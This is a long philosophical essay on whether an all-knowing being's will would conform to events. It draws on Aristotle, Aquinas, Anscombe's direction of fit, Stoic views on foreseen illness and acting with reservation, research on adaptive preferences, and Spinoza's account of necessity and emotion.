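# Does Perfect Knowledge Bring the Will into Agreement with What Happens?

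## What would it mean for a will to agree with events?

Philosophers and theologians have long disagreed about how knowledge affects the will. Some have held that a being who knew everything would want exactly what happens. Others hold that it would at least have the right values. Still others hold that knowledge determines nothing about what anyone wants, so two beings could know all the same truths and want opposite things. The dispute belongs to ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral statements mean and whether any of them are true) and the theory of action, and for much of its history it was also about God. It is difficult partly because the word "will" covers several states of mind, and a person can have one without the others.

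### Wish, intention and acceptance

Suppose a being knows that a fever will kill a child tomorrow and that nothing it can do will prevent the death. The being may still wish that the child would live. To wish, in the sense used here, is to want something to be so, whether or not one can bring it about or believes it will happen. An intention, by contrast, is a state of being settled on doing something, and the only thing left to do is to sit with the child and comfort her. The being accepts the death if it approves of it, all things considered, and would not have it otherwise. A parent who has given up hope of a cure is resigned to the death, but she has accepted it only if she would leave things as they are even with the power to change them.

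In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished wishing from choosing. People can sensibly wish for immortality, or for an athlete to win, but anyone who claimed to choose something impossible would seem silly, because we choose only what we think we could bring about ourselves. Aristotle's "choice" is narrower than intention, since it requires deliberation, but the same restriction seems to apply to intention, so the being cannot settle on saving a child it knows it cannot save.

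Thomas Aquinas took up the distinction in the thirteenth century. In *Whether choice is only of possible things*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that the complete act of the will concerns only what is possible for the agent. Willing the impossible is an incomplete act, which he says some call "velleity", meaning that one would will the thing if it were possible. Agreement becomes very easy to reach if only the complete act counts as will. The being at the bedside then has no will that the child should live, so nothing in its will conflicts with her death.

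The theory of desire offers a modern version of the same move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Critics point to desires that no action could serve, such as the desire never to have been born. A defender can say that these are only wishes, or that the disposition exists but can't be acted on. On a rival account, which ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, the being plainly desires that the child live, since the prospect of her death distresses it. The argument below does not depend on which account of desire is right. The being minds that the child will die, and leaving this out of a theory of desire does not establish that the being agrees with what happens.

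A being's will agrees with events when everything it wills happens and it wills everything that happens. Both conditions are necessary, because a being that willed nothing would meet the first, since nothing it willed would fail to happen, but it would not will what happened.

- If will means wish, the being at the bedside fails on both counts. It wants a recovery that will not come, and does not want a death that will.
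- If will means intention, it may do rather well, because it intends to comfort the child and does so. But it cannot intend everything that happens, since the fever is not its doing. Only a being that brought about every event could do that.
- If will means acceptance, everything turns on whether it approves of each event as it occurs, this death included.

So the same being can agree with events in what it intends and disagree with them in what it wishes.

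### What an all-knowing being knows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives, as one of several standard definitions of omniscience, or perfect knowledge, knowing every truth and believing no falsehood. It adds that the clause about falsehood contributes little, since a being that knows something can hardly also believe its denial. Theologians usually list omniscience beside omnipotence and perfect goodness, but the definition mentions neither, so anyone who thinks that an all-knowing being must be good, or must get its way, has to argue for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge* notes that followers of Jainism allow that some human beings are omniscient.

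Philosophers dispute whether the definition covers some kinds of knowledge. The oldest dispute is about future free acts. If a being already knows what someone will do tomorrow, it is hard to see how that person could do anything else, and many recent philosophers of religion respond by denying that omniscience extends to such acts. The fever example avoids this dispute as long as the death doesn't depend on anyone's free choice. Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz, for instance, limit God's foreknowledge to what is causally inevitable, which would still include a fatal infection that no treatment could stop.

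First-person knowledge raises a different problem. Norman Kretzmann argued in 1966 that when Jones knows that he himself is in the hospital, he knows something that nobody else can know. If Jones had amnesia, he could know this without believing that Jones is in the hospital. He could also read in a newspaper that Jones is there without realizing that he is Jones. Edward Wierenga has developed one reply, which treats truths as relative to a person and a time. On this view, an omniscient being knows that "I am in the hospital" is true from Jones's perspective, but need not believe it from its own.

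A related dispute is whether an omniscient being knows what others' experiences are like. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that such a being would completely grasp every conscious being's point of view, which she calls omnisubjectivity. If she is right, the being at the bedside knows both that the child is afraid and how her fear feels to her, and that might affect what it wants.

The phrase "every truth" may also fail to pick out a definite totality. Patrick Grim argued that there is no set of all truths. If there were, each of its subsets would have a distinct truth about whether some chosen truth belongs to it. The set would then have at least as many members as subsets, but Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members. Alvin Plantinga replied that a being can know every truth without there being a set of them. If he is right, the definition above still works,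 because it refers only to "every" truth and doesn't require a set.

### The shopping list and the detective

The being knows that the child will die, but that does not settle whether it wants her to. The standard explanation starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which begins by distinguishing predictions from expressions of intention. "The child will die tomorrow" is a prediction, while "I will sit with her" ordinarily expresses an intention. Later in the book, Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if a list doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains.

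Later philosophers called this difference "direction of fit". Beliefs are like the detective's list in that we should change them when they don't match the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's list in that we try to change the world to match them.

This explains why news of the child's condition affects belief and wish differently. If someone believes that she will recover and then learns that she will not, he has to give up the belief, because to believe something is to take it to be true, and he now knows that it is false. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists aiming at truth among the features that philosophers commonly treat as essential to belief.) The news also leaves his wish that she recover unfulfilled, which is a misfortune but not an error. Because the wish was never an opinion about what would happen, he can keep it without contradicting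 anything he knows.

The idea has been hard to make precise. In 1994 Michael Smith proposed a test based on what happens when a person perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to endure and to dispose the person to act. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) object that the test runs into trouble on either reading of "perceives". If perceiving is only having an appearance, it need not dislodge the belief. An experienced driver who seems to see puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry. If perceiving includes believing what one sees, the test uses the notion of belief to explain belief.

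Sobel and Copp's other counterexample bears more directly on agreement with events. Sue supports whichever football team has been winning. She sincerely wants the 49ers to win, but the desire disappears once she sees them losing. Her desire follows the facts, much as a belief would. They add that a settled contentment with not having seen Paris would tend to drive out the desire to see it, so acceptance can also displace a wish, while knowledge alone need not.

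These objections count against defining belief and desire by direction of fit. They don't refute the more modest point needed here, that knowing a wish will go unfulfilled does not by itself make it a mistake to keep the wish. Sobel and Copp agree that different norms govern belief and desire. But Sue's case also shows that direction of fit can't rule out a will that agrees with events. A being could support the entire course of history as a fair-weather fan supports a winning team, and the question is whether knowing everything would make it do so.

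### Three claims about knowledge and the will

It is easy to run together three quite different claims about what perfect knowledge would do.

One reading, the conformity claim, is that knowledge makes the will follow events. If so, the being at the bedside, if it understood fully, would stop wishing for the child to live, or would come to approve of her death. Its will would be like the detective's list, which is changed to match what is in the basket.

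The control claim is that knowledge makes events follow the will. The being keeps its own desires and always fulfills them because it knows how. Religious doctrines of providence, on which a good and rational order or god arranges the course of events, describe a world of this kind. Directing every event would require a great deal of knowledge, but the control claim depends on the reverse inference, that a being with perfect knowledge could direct events. The fever example remains a difficulty for this inference, because the being knows everything about the disease, including that nothing it can do will help.

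If either claim is true of the wish, what the being wants matches what happens. The claims differ over which of the two changes to fit the other.

According to the right-values claim, a being who knew everything would want what is worth wanting, whether or not it happens. The claim doesn't directly address whether that being's will would agree with events. Aristotle wrote that the good person differs from others perhaps most of all by seeing the truth in each case. He thus treats correct judgment as a mark of goodness, while the right-values claim is that complete knowledge would make a being good.

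In *The Enchiridion*, Augustine described a case in which someone with right values wants something other than what happens. A good son wants his father to live, although God wills that the father die. A bad son wants his father to die, which is what God wills and what will happen. Augustine judged that the good son's love is still more in harmony with God's good will than the bad son's lack of love, because it matters what is proper for a human being to want and what his motive is for wanting it.

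Ignorance of what God wills might excuse the good son. The apostle Paul's friends, Augustine's next example, knew more. They had heard a prophecy of the evils awaiting Paul in Jerusalem and did not want him to go. Augustine counted them as truer servants of God, though they opposed God's purpose, than the people who carried it out. But they could take the prophecy as a warning and try to keep Paul at home, and they did not know that God intended him to suffer. The clearest case is a person who knows for certain both what will happen and that God wills it. Aquinas devoted an article to that case in *Question Twenty-Three*, on God's will, where he asks whether we must will what we know God wills.

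### Right values in a bad world

Augustine could assume that whatever God wills is good. Without some such assumption, the conformity claim and the right-values claim cannot both be true. The argument is short:

1. A being with right values does not want bad events to happen.
2. Some events are bad.
3. So some events happen that a being with right values does not want.
4. A being in agreement with events wants everything that happens.
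5. So no being with right values is in agreement with events.

Steps 1 and 4 do little more than define right values and agreement. Anyone who wants to keep both claims must therefore deny step 2 and hold that no events are bad, or none in the relevant way.

How good the world would have to be depends on the sense of "will". Suppose the child's death is bad in itself but necessary for some greater good. A being with right values might accept the death because it would not choose any of the alternatives. It might still wish that she could have lived, as a patient who agrees to an amputation wishes that he did not need one. So a world that is good on balance, and in which every evil is necessary, is enough for the being to accept what happens but may not be enough for it to wish for nothing different. Intention does not require a good world, because the being can comfort the child and mean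 to do so even in a bad one.

Agreement alone is not evidence of right values. A being that delighted in suffering would agree more fully with a world of torment than any decent person could.

### What each claim needs

A defender of the conformity claim needs a link between knowing that something will happen and wanting it, or at least approving of it. Direction of fit does not provide one. The defender might argue that a wish against the inevitable always rests on an error that knowledge would remove, or that understanding why a thing must happen removes the wish that it would not. They might also argue that everything that happens is good and that a perfect knower would see this. This last argument relies on the right-values claim and on a very strong claim about the world.

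The control claim holds only if the being has power over everything, including the fever, as well as knowledge. The being must also still be able to make up its mind, and it is not obvious that it can if it already knows everything it will ever do.

The right-values claim requires three premises. The first is moral realism, the view that some truths about what is good hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The second is that an omniscient being knows these truths in their own right, since many philosophers think they cannot be derived from facts about what is alone. The third is that knowing them affects what the being wants. This conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the theory as pretty standard in the philosophy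 of mind and extends it to every cognitive state, including knowledge.

The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Direction of Fit* (2013) reports that some philosophers have tried to ground the Humean theory in direction of fit. But the Humean theory is a much stronger thesis than the one the shopping list supports. A wish can survive the knowledge that it will go unfulfilled, but this does not show that knowledge can never produce a wish. The defender of right values has to show that it sometimes does: that a being who knew the child's death to be bad, or who knew her fear from the inside, would for that reason want her to live.

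## Would a wise person who foresaw the future want it?

The Stoics defended something close to the conformity claim. Chrysippus, who led their school from about 230 to 206 BCE, did most to systematize its doctrines. None of his books survives complete, but *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments* records a teacher from about three centuries later quoting him on foreknowledge. Chrysippus said that while the future is uncertain, he always holds on to the things that help preserve his natural condition, because God gave him the ability to choose them. Health is one example. But if he knew that he was fated to be sick, he would move towards the sickness, just as a foot, if it had a mind, would step into the mud.

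Epictetus told his students that the philosophers were right to say that a good man who foresaw the future would cooperate in his own sickness, death and mutilation. He thought the rest of us should go on choosing what naturally suits us, but only because we don't know what is coming. On this view, a wise person prefers health to sickness partly out of ignorance, and would sometimes give up that preference if he knew more.

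George Long, who translated Epictetus into English in the nineteenth century, could see why someone who believed that events are wisely arranged would submit to what he foresaw. But if Epictetus meant that the man would actively help to bring it about, Long thought the saying was perhaps "too hard to deal with". Chrysippus does seem to have meant both acceptance and intention. Brennan (2000), in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, translates him as saying that he would "have an impulse" for the illness. For the Stoics, an impulse is the state of mind that produces action.

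### Why the Stoics pursued health at all

The claim is easier to understand given the Stoic view that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. The Stoics called everything else, including health, wealth, pain and death, "indifferent", meaning that it makes no difference to whether a person's life goes well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, one of their arguments was that a good thing must always benefit, just as a hot thing always heats, but health and wealth no more benefit people than harm them, so they are not good. The Stoics accepted the consequence that a virtuous person on the rack is as happy as he was before the torture.

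The Stoics called health, wealth and reputation "preferred" indifferents, which a wise person selects in normal circumstances, and called their opposites "dispreferred". So the wise person eats sensibly and exercises, even though being healthy will not make him any happier.

Ancient critics thought it was incoherent to say that health is not a good but should still be pursued. If health contributes to happiness, it is a good, even if the Stoics deny it. If it doesn't, and people should pursue it anyway, then happiness is not the only thing worth pursuing for its own sake, as the Stoics said it was. In response to this problem, *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents* by Klein suggests that the preferred status of health is a kind of evidence. Nature usually keeps living things healthy, so in the absence of other information a person has reason to believe that nature's plan requires him to pursue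 health. Klein presents this as a reconstruction, since the surviving texts do not fully spell it out.

A story Epictetus borrowed from Xenophon shows how such evidence can be overridden. Chrysantas was about to strike an enemy when he heard the trumpet sound the retreat, and he held back, thinking it better to obey his general than to follow his own inclination. A soldier in battle can usually assume that his general wants him to strike, but once he hears the trumpet, he knows what his general wants. If Klein is right, Chrysippus's remark about sickness follows naturally, because health was a clue to what God intended, and the clue is worthless to someone who knows that God intends him to be ill.

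The doctrine of indifferents also addresses a difficulty from the previous section, where a patient agreed to an amputation but still wished he did not need one. A Stoic would say that the patient has nothing to regret, because a leg was never a good. If the Stoic is right, the patient can go beyond accepting the operation and wish for nothing different.

### The foot and the body

Why should a foot want to go into the mud? Epictetus explains that if we consider a foot by itself, its natural condition is to be clean. If we consider it as part of a body, it is sometimes right for it to step in mud, tread on thorns, or even be cut off for the sake of the rest. In the same way, a person considered alone would naturally live to old age in wealth and health. As part of a larger whole, he may have to fall ill, run into danger or die early. We can set out the argument like this:

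1. Everything that happens is fated.
2. Fate carries out the plan of a good and rational god, and every event serves the good of the whole.
3. Each person is a part of that whole, and a part should prefer the good of the whole to its own.
4. So anyone who knows that an event will happen should want it to happen.

The second premise is very strong, and it has to be, because if the plan were good overall but included some pointless suffering, a person could approve of the plan and still object to the suffering. The Stoics held the strong version, since they believed God directs the world down to its smallest details.

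Wrongdoing is a problem for the Stoic argument that a wise person who foresaw the future would want it. The Stoics could say that a fever is not an evil, but they could not say the same about a tyrant's cruelty, because they held that vice is an evil. If the cruelty is fated too, the argument implies that someone who foresaw it should want the tyrant to be cruel. Epictetus mostly responds to injustice by telling the victim that he has done his own part and that the wrongdoer's part is the wrongdoer's concern. This may be good advice for staying calm, but it doesn't show that the cruelty was worth wanting. Leibniz's account of providence faces a similar problem.

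The third premise relies heavily on the comparison with a foot. We can say who benefits when a surgeon removes a foot to save a patient, but it is much harder to say who benefits when a child dies of a fever. The Stoics answered that the universe is itself a living being, and that God is present throughout it as an animal's life force is present throughout its body. Someone who doubts that the universe is alive may reasonably doubt that it has a good of its own for anyone to prefer.

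### Foreknowledge without providence

Suppose that events are fated but nobody arranged them for the best. Chrysantas had a reason to lower his sword because the trumpet call was his general's order. If he had known that a passing child had blown the trumpet, the sound would have given him no such reason. Similarly, learning that blind causes will make him ill next week gives someone no reason to want the illness.

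We can make the same point by comparing three worlds in which the same fever kills the same child. A good god planned the first, nobody planned the second, and a malicious god planned the third. The being at the bedside foresees the death equally well in all three, but the Stoic argument gives it a reason to want the death only in the first, so foreknowledge alone does not supply that reason. In the third world, the being would have some reason to oppose the plan.

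The Stoics had another argument that doesn't mention providence. Brennan discusses some verses by Cleanthes, who led the school between Zeno and Chrysippus, in which Reason asks Spirit what it wants. Spirit wants everything to happen as it desires. On Brennan's interpretation, Reason can reply that Spirit would get this if events came to match its desires, or if it changed its desires to match events. Since Spirit controls only its desires, it should change those. Epictetus likewise promised his students a desire that is never disappointed.

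This is a reason to avoid disappointment, and a person could do that by giving up the wish for health without coming to wish for sickness. It also recommends the change for the sake of comfort. A parent might refuse a drug that would make her content with her child's death, and she could do so without any false belief about the child or the drug. Brennan adds that the Stoics thought it foolish to keep wanting what has become impossible. Continuing to try to bring it about is certainly foolish, but a person can wish for something without trying to get it. Spinoza later argued that understanding why things must happen weakens such wishes, and his argument doesn't rely on a god who acts for purposes.

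Even given providence, knowing the future only partly explains why a wise person would want it. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* defends the view that, for the Stoics, every intentional action depends on two judgments, that something is good and that a particular action is appropriate in light of it. If so, Chrysippus can move towards sickness without thinking it good. He thinks it good to live in agreement with nature, and he already thought so when he was looking after his health.

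Epictetus says we should consult diviners the way a traveler asks which of two roads leads to his destination, with no preference for either road. But the answer helps only someone who already has a destination. A traveler going elsewhere could hear the same directions and take the other road.

A Stoic would reply that knowledge also supplies the goal. The Stoics identified virtue with knowledge and thought an impulse is a kind of judgment, so they saw no need for a separate desire. Someone who knew everything would know that agreement with nature is good and would be moved by knowing it. But this is the right-values claim, and the Stoic case for conformity depends on it.

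### Acting with reservation

People who can't foresee the future learn what was fated only when it happens. The Stoics advised them to act "with reservation". Brennan finds the Greek term in only six passages by or about the Stoics, none of which defines it. Seneca, who wrote in Latin, gives examples. A wise man thinks "I shall sail, if nothing occurs", and he will go out in freezing weather to a dinner he promised to attend, but not in snow.

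According to one of the Greek passages, from an anthology by Stobaeus, nothing happens contrary to the wise person's desires or impulses, because he has all of them with reservation. That would be remarkable for someone who does not know what will happen. Brad Inwood proposed an explanation in a 1985 book on early Stoic psychology, which Brennan quotes. On his account, the wise person judges only that it is fitting for him to be healthy unless something interferes or Zeus has planned otherwise. If he stays well, he gets what he wanted, and if he falls ill, Zeus must have planned it, so the exception applies and his impulse has not been frustrated.

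Brennan argues that this can't be what the Stoics meant, although he is careful to say that his target is more definite than anything Inwood wrote. The clause could go in either of two places:

- (It is fitting that I be healthy), unless something interferes.
- It is fitting that (I be healthy, unless something interferes).

If the clause is outside the impulse, the impulse is simply to be healthy, and illness still frustrates it. Worse, the whole thought is no longer an impulse. Brennan compares it to thinking that if a mad dog bit him and gave him gangrene, he would want his leg amputated. He can think this without wanting an amputation now or trying to get one. A wise person whose impulses all took this form would have to find out what Zeus had planned before he could do anything.

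If the clause is part of the thought, the thought is a real impulse, but its object is peculiar. Let H stand for "I am healthy" and Z for "Zeus wills that I not be healthy". The wise person then has an impulse towards the truth of "if not Z, then H". Brennan raises three objections.

First, the Stoics had an unusual theory of conditionals. They counted "if p, then q" as true only when p conflicts with the denial of q, which means roughly that the two are logically incompatible. So actually becoming healthy would not be enough to make the conditional true or to satisfy the impulse.

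Brennan also points out that "if not Z, then H" can't be false in the Stoics' world, where Zeus has a will about everything and always gets his way. The wise person knows this, so he knows that nothing he does will affect whether the conditional is true. The same is true of being sick unless Zeus wills otherwise. An impulse towards something that is bound to be true gives him no reason to eat dinner or stay away from cliffs.

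His last objection is that "if not Z, then H" is logically equivalent to "if not H, then Z". Wanting to be healthy unless Zeus wills otherwise would then be the same as wanting Zeus to will otherwise unless one is healthy. Someone with this supposedly humble attitude would be telling God what to will.

The second objection seems the most serious. An impulse that every possible outcome would satisfy can never be frustrated, but it also can't guide anyone's choices. A defender of Inwood's reading could say that the Stoics never applied their theory of conditionals to impulses, or that wanting one thing doesn't commit a person to wanting whatever is logically equivalent to it, but neither reply solves this problem.

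On Brennan's own, simpler account, a wise person has a plain impulse to be healthy tomorrow and believes that he will be healthy unless it is fated otherwise. If he wakes up ill, the impulse has been frustrated but the belief was true. This fits Seneca's remark that things turn out as the wise man thought they would, though not always as he desired. The wise man then drops his impulse towards health and acquires one towards illness. Impulses concern the future, so if he has a one-day flu, he selects the rest of the day's flu. Stobaeus reports that nothing happens contrary to the wise person's impulses, which Brennan takes to mean the impulses he has at the time. Chrysippus's remark supports this, because it describes one impulse for when he doesn't know what will happen and another for when he does, and neither contains an "unless".

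On this account, reservation is part of the wise person's beliefs about what will happen rather than his desires. It protects him from surprise and helps him adjust. Epictetus advised parents to tell themselves, as they kiss a child, that the child may die tomorrow. A parent who did this might be less shocked by the fever, but she could still wish that her child would live. To give up that wish, she must also believe that it would not have been better if the child had lived. According to Brennan, a Stoic would believe this because he thinks a providential god determines everything that happens. So the wise person who cannot foresee events relies on providence just as much as the one who can.

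The wise person also agrees with events only after the fact. Brennan says that as a person becomes wise, the delay between God willing something and that person willing it becomes vanishingly small. Someone who foresaw everything would have no delay and would not need reservation.

### The idle argument

If everything is fated, why should a wise person do anything? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, ancient philosophers knew this challenge as the "idle argument", and it went roughly as follows:

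1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in consulting a doctor.

Chrysippus replied that some events are fated together. You may be fated to recover because you consult a doctor, in which case it is false that you would have recovered without one. The mistake is to treat a fated event as one that will happen no matter what else happens. Another version of the argument leaves out fate and starts from the premise that if you will recover, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor. His reply seems to work here too, although it is less clear which step is at fault.

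The reply also affects what cooperating with a foreseen illness involves. If Chrysippus knew only that he would be ill on Tuesday, he would have no reason to refuse treatment on Wednesday, since a doctor's visit and a recovery might also be fated. Cooperating with the illness would then include calling the doctor. What he should do depends on how much of the future he knows, and if he knows all of it, he already knows whether he will call.

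Epictetus admired a woman who did not cooperate with an outcome she had been told to expect. She planned to send a month's provisions to Gratilla, whom the emperor Domitian had banished. When a man told her that Domitian would seize them, she answered that she would rather have him seize everything than fail to send them. A Stoic could say that she had only a warning and did not know for certain what was fated, but her case still shows that Epictetus did not treat every predicted outcome as something to aim at.

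Chrysippus's reply shows that our actions can make a difference in a fated world, but not that the results are worth wanting. The being at the bedside has a reason to comfort the child, because doing so may make her less afraid, but this doesn't give it a reason to approve of her death.

### Sour grapes

People may come to want what they expect without help from philosophy. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable, and used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what a person can get, without her choosing or noticing the adjustment. He contrasted this with deliberately changing one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended.

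An all-knowing being could not use the fox's method, because the fox stops wanting the grapes by coming to believe something false about them. A being that knew exactly how sweet they were would have to stop wanting them despite that knowledge.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people adjust in this way to events that have not happened yet. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans, varying how likely a win for George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed and measuring how desirable respondents found each result. An earlier working paper on the survey, *Sour Grapes and Sweet Lemons* (Jost, Jimenez and Kay, 2001), reported that Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when his chances seemed better, even if they opposed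 him. Nonpartisans' ratings had no linear relation to likelihood. The 2002 article added a second study and concluded from both that people adjust their judgments only when they have some personal involvement in the outcome.

These findings are some evidence that expecting an event can make people like it more. They are weaker evidence that people come to want it, because a Democrat could rate a Bush victory less harshly than before and still want Gore to win.

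In three field studies published in 2018, Kristin Laurin compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after an expected change took effect. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalized the new situation more once it had begun. Laurin tested several alternative explanations, but she could not assign the changes at random, so something else about those days may have contributed. If she is right, people who knew a change was coming still adjusted to it further when it arrived.

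Even if people tend to want whatever they expect, it doesn't follow that they are right to. Kay and colleagues changed how likely a Bush victory seemed, but not what Bush would do in office. A Democrat whose opinion of him improved had learned nothing in his favor. She might say that a candidate's popularity is a sign of his merits, but nonpartisans could have drawn the same inference, and their ratings did not improve in this way.

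If expecting an event were enough to make wanting it reasonable, two people who disagreed only about what would happen could reasonably want opposite results. A prisoner who expected to be tortured would also have a reason to want to be tortured.

It also matters whether someone can endorse the explanation of her own change of mind. According to ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, people are motivated to defend existing social arrangements, often without being aware of it. A Democrat who discovered that she had warmed to Bush only because a survey made him look likely to win would have good reason to distrust her new opinion. Chrysippus would not have this problem, because he already knows why he would move towards the sickness and thinks it is a good reason. To show he is wrong, a critic would have to argue that the world is not providentially ordered, or that a person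 is not related to it as a foot is to a body.

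## Does understanding that things must happen change what one wants?

The Stoics thought a wise person would want what happens because a good god had planned it. In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza tried to reach a similar conclusion without assuming such a plan. He used "God" and "Nature" as two names for one thing, and he denied that it acts for any purpose, because acting for a purpose would mean wanting something it lacked. Pereboom (1994), in *Stoic Psychotherapy in Descartes and Spinoza*, points out that this rules out the Stoic practice of judging events by God's aims. Spinoza relied instead on the necessity of events, and concluded that insofar as we understand things, "we cannot desire anything save that which is necessary".

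### Why nothing could have been otherwise

Spinoza's *Ethics* has the form of a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. In Part One, he argues that everything follows from God's nature, just as it follows from the nature of a triangle that its angles add up to two right angles. He concludes that nothing is contingent, and that things could not have come about in any other way or order. He thought we call some events contingent only because we don't know their causes.

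Interpreters disagree about how strictly Spinoza meant that things must happen, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza*. He certainly held that earlier causes and the laws of nature determine every event. On that view alone, the child at the bedside was bound to die once she caught the fever, but there might have been a different history in which she never caught it. Some commentators think he also held that the actual world is the only possible one. Her survival would then be as impossible as a triangle whose angles add up to three right angles, and anyone who wishes she had lived seems to be wishing for something impossible.

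### Two senses of "will"

In Part Two, Spinoza states that will and understanding are one and the same. He had just explained that by "will" he meant the mind's power to affirm or deny that something is true, and not the desire with which it seeks or avoids things. His claim therefore does not establish that an all-knowing being would desire everything that happens.

Spinoza was arguing against René Descartes, who thought that the intellect presents an idea and a separate act of will then accepts or rejects it. Spinoza replied that an idea already includes an affirmation. A mind that perceived a winged horse and nothing else would take the horse to be there. Adults can imagine one without believing in it only because their other ideas rule it out. So the being at the bedside "wills" the child's death only in the sense that it judges that she will die. Like the detective's list, this judgment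 describes what happens, and the being may still want her to live.

Spinoza applied his result to every volition, including decisions to act. On this view, as Pereboom explains it, deciding to eat a piece of pie is just seeing that as the best thing to do. Spinoza accepted that a man equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would die, presumably because he would see neither as better. Pereboom finds the theory more plausible for belief than for action. Even if it is right about action, it ties the will to judgments about what is best. To will the child's death, the being would have to judge that it is for the best, as well as know that it will happen.

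### What a reasoning mind strives for

Part Three introduces another sense of "will", which is closer to desire. Everything strives, as far as it can, to persist in its own being, and this striving is its essence. Spinoza calls the striving "will" when he considers it in the mind alone, and "appetite" when he considers it in mind and body together. Desire is appetite we are conscious of. He adds that we judge things good because we want them, rather than wanting them because we judge them good.

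A will to go on living seems bound to conflict with events. Spinoza argued that only an external cause can destroy a thing, so no one's nature leads them to seek their own destruction. Yet something eventually destroys every human body, as when a fever kills a child who is striving to live.

In Part Four of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that the mind, insofar as it reasons, strives only to understand, and counts things as useful only if they help it do so. Events that would ruin most people's plans need not frustrate that striving. A merchant who wants to be rich loses something when his ship sinks, but if he wanted only to understand the world, he could study why it sank. Death is a harder case, since it seems to end his studies. Part of Spinoza's answer is that something in the mind is eternal, although Pereboom finds his argument for this unsuccessful.

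If Spinoza is right about what reasoning leads us to want, then a mind, insofar as it reasons, wants nothing that conflicts with the order of nature. But this is only partial agreement with events, since a mind that wants only to understand events may not want the events themselves. Spinoza addresses this by saying that if we clearly understand that we are part of nature, the better part of us "will assuredly acquiesce in what befalls us". To support this claim about acceptance, he needs an account of how understanding changes our emotions.

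### How necessity weakens an emotion

In Part Five, Spinoza argues that the mind has more power over its emotions to the extent that it understands all things as necessary. He thinks experience confirms this. The pain of losing something lessens once we see that we could not have kept it. Nobody pities a baby because it can't walk or talk, although we would if most people were born fully grown.

Spinoza thought that we feel most strongly about things we imagine without considering their causes. A man who thinks his neighbor simply chose to insult him directs all his anger at the neighbor. He has less reason to do so if he sees the insult as the result of a chain of causes going back to before the neighbor was born. Spinoza recommended reflecting in advance that people, like everything else, act from necessity. He admitted that someone who had suffered a serious wrong would still overcome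 his anger only after a struggle.

The effect on grief is less clear. In Part Four of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that we feel more strongly about what we think necessary than about what we think merely possible, because to think of a thing as necessary is to affirm that it exists. Across Parts Four and Five, he ranks emotions by how we think of their objects. They are strongest towards things we imagine without considering causes, weaker towards things we see as necessary, and weaker still towards things that may or may not happen. So the effect of learning that an event is necessary depends on how someone thought of it before. A mother who could think only of her daughter's death might grow calmer by considering its causes. If she had believed that her daughter might recover, learning that recovery was impossible should make her grief worse.

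Spinoza also made the bolder claim that a passion, meaning an emotion we do not fully cause ourselves, stops being a passion as soon as we form a clear and distinct idea of it. Pereboom objects that understanding such an emotion would show us its outside causes, not remove them. He credits the philosopher Jonathan Bennett with the underlying point that learning an emotion's causal history doesn't change that history. If the fever causes a mother's grief, it is still the cause after she understands exactly how.

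Pereboom suggests that the method may also work by turning our attention from what other people did to our own part in producing an emotion, so that we become less absorbed in anger or fear. This could help a person, but not a being that knew everything. Such a being would always be aware of the outside causes, just as it couldn't persuade itself, as the fox did, that the grapes it couldn't reach were sour.

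### The limits Spinoza set

Spinoza claimed only that understanding would bring "the better part of ourselves", the part that understands, into agreement with nature. In his view, people are always subject to passions because they are always part of nature and outside causes are far stronger than they are. He criticized the Stoics for thinking that we could have absolute control over our emotions. In Part Five, he said that if knowledge does not destroy the passions completely, it at least makes them a very small part of the mind.

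Spinoza also denied that truth has any special power over emotion. He observed that the sun still looks about two hundred feet away after we learn its real distance. False news can end a justified fear, just as accurate news can end a mistaken one. He concluded that true knowledge of good and evil restrains an emotion only insofar as that knowledge is itself a stronger emotion. He used this to explain weakness of will, in which people see the better course but follow the worse.

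This limit applies to human beings, whose knowledge is always partial. Spinoza thought that passions depend entirely on inadequate ideas, meaning incomplete or confused ones, so a mind with only adequate ideas would have no passions to restrain. He also thought that knowledge of evil is simply sadness we are conscious of, and that sadness depends on inadequate ideas. A mind with only adequate ideas would therefore "form no conception of evil", and since good and evil are correlative, it would have no conception of good either.

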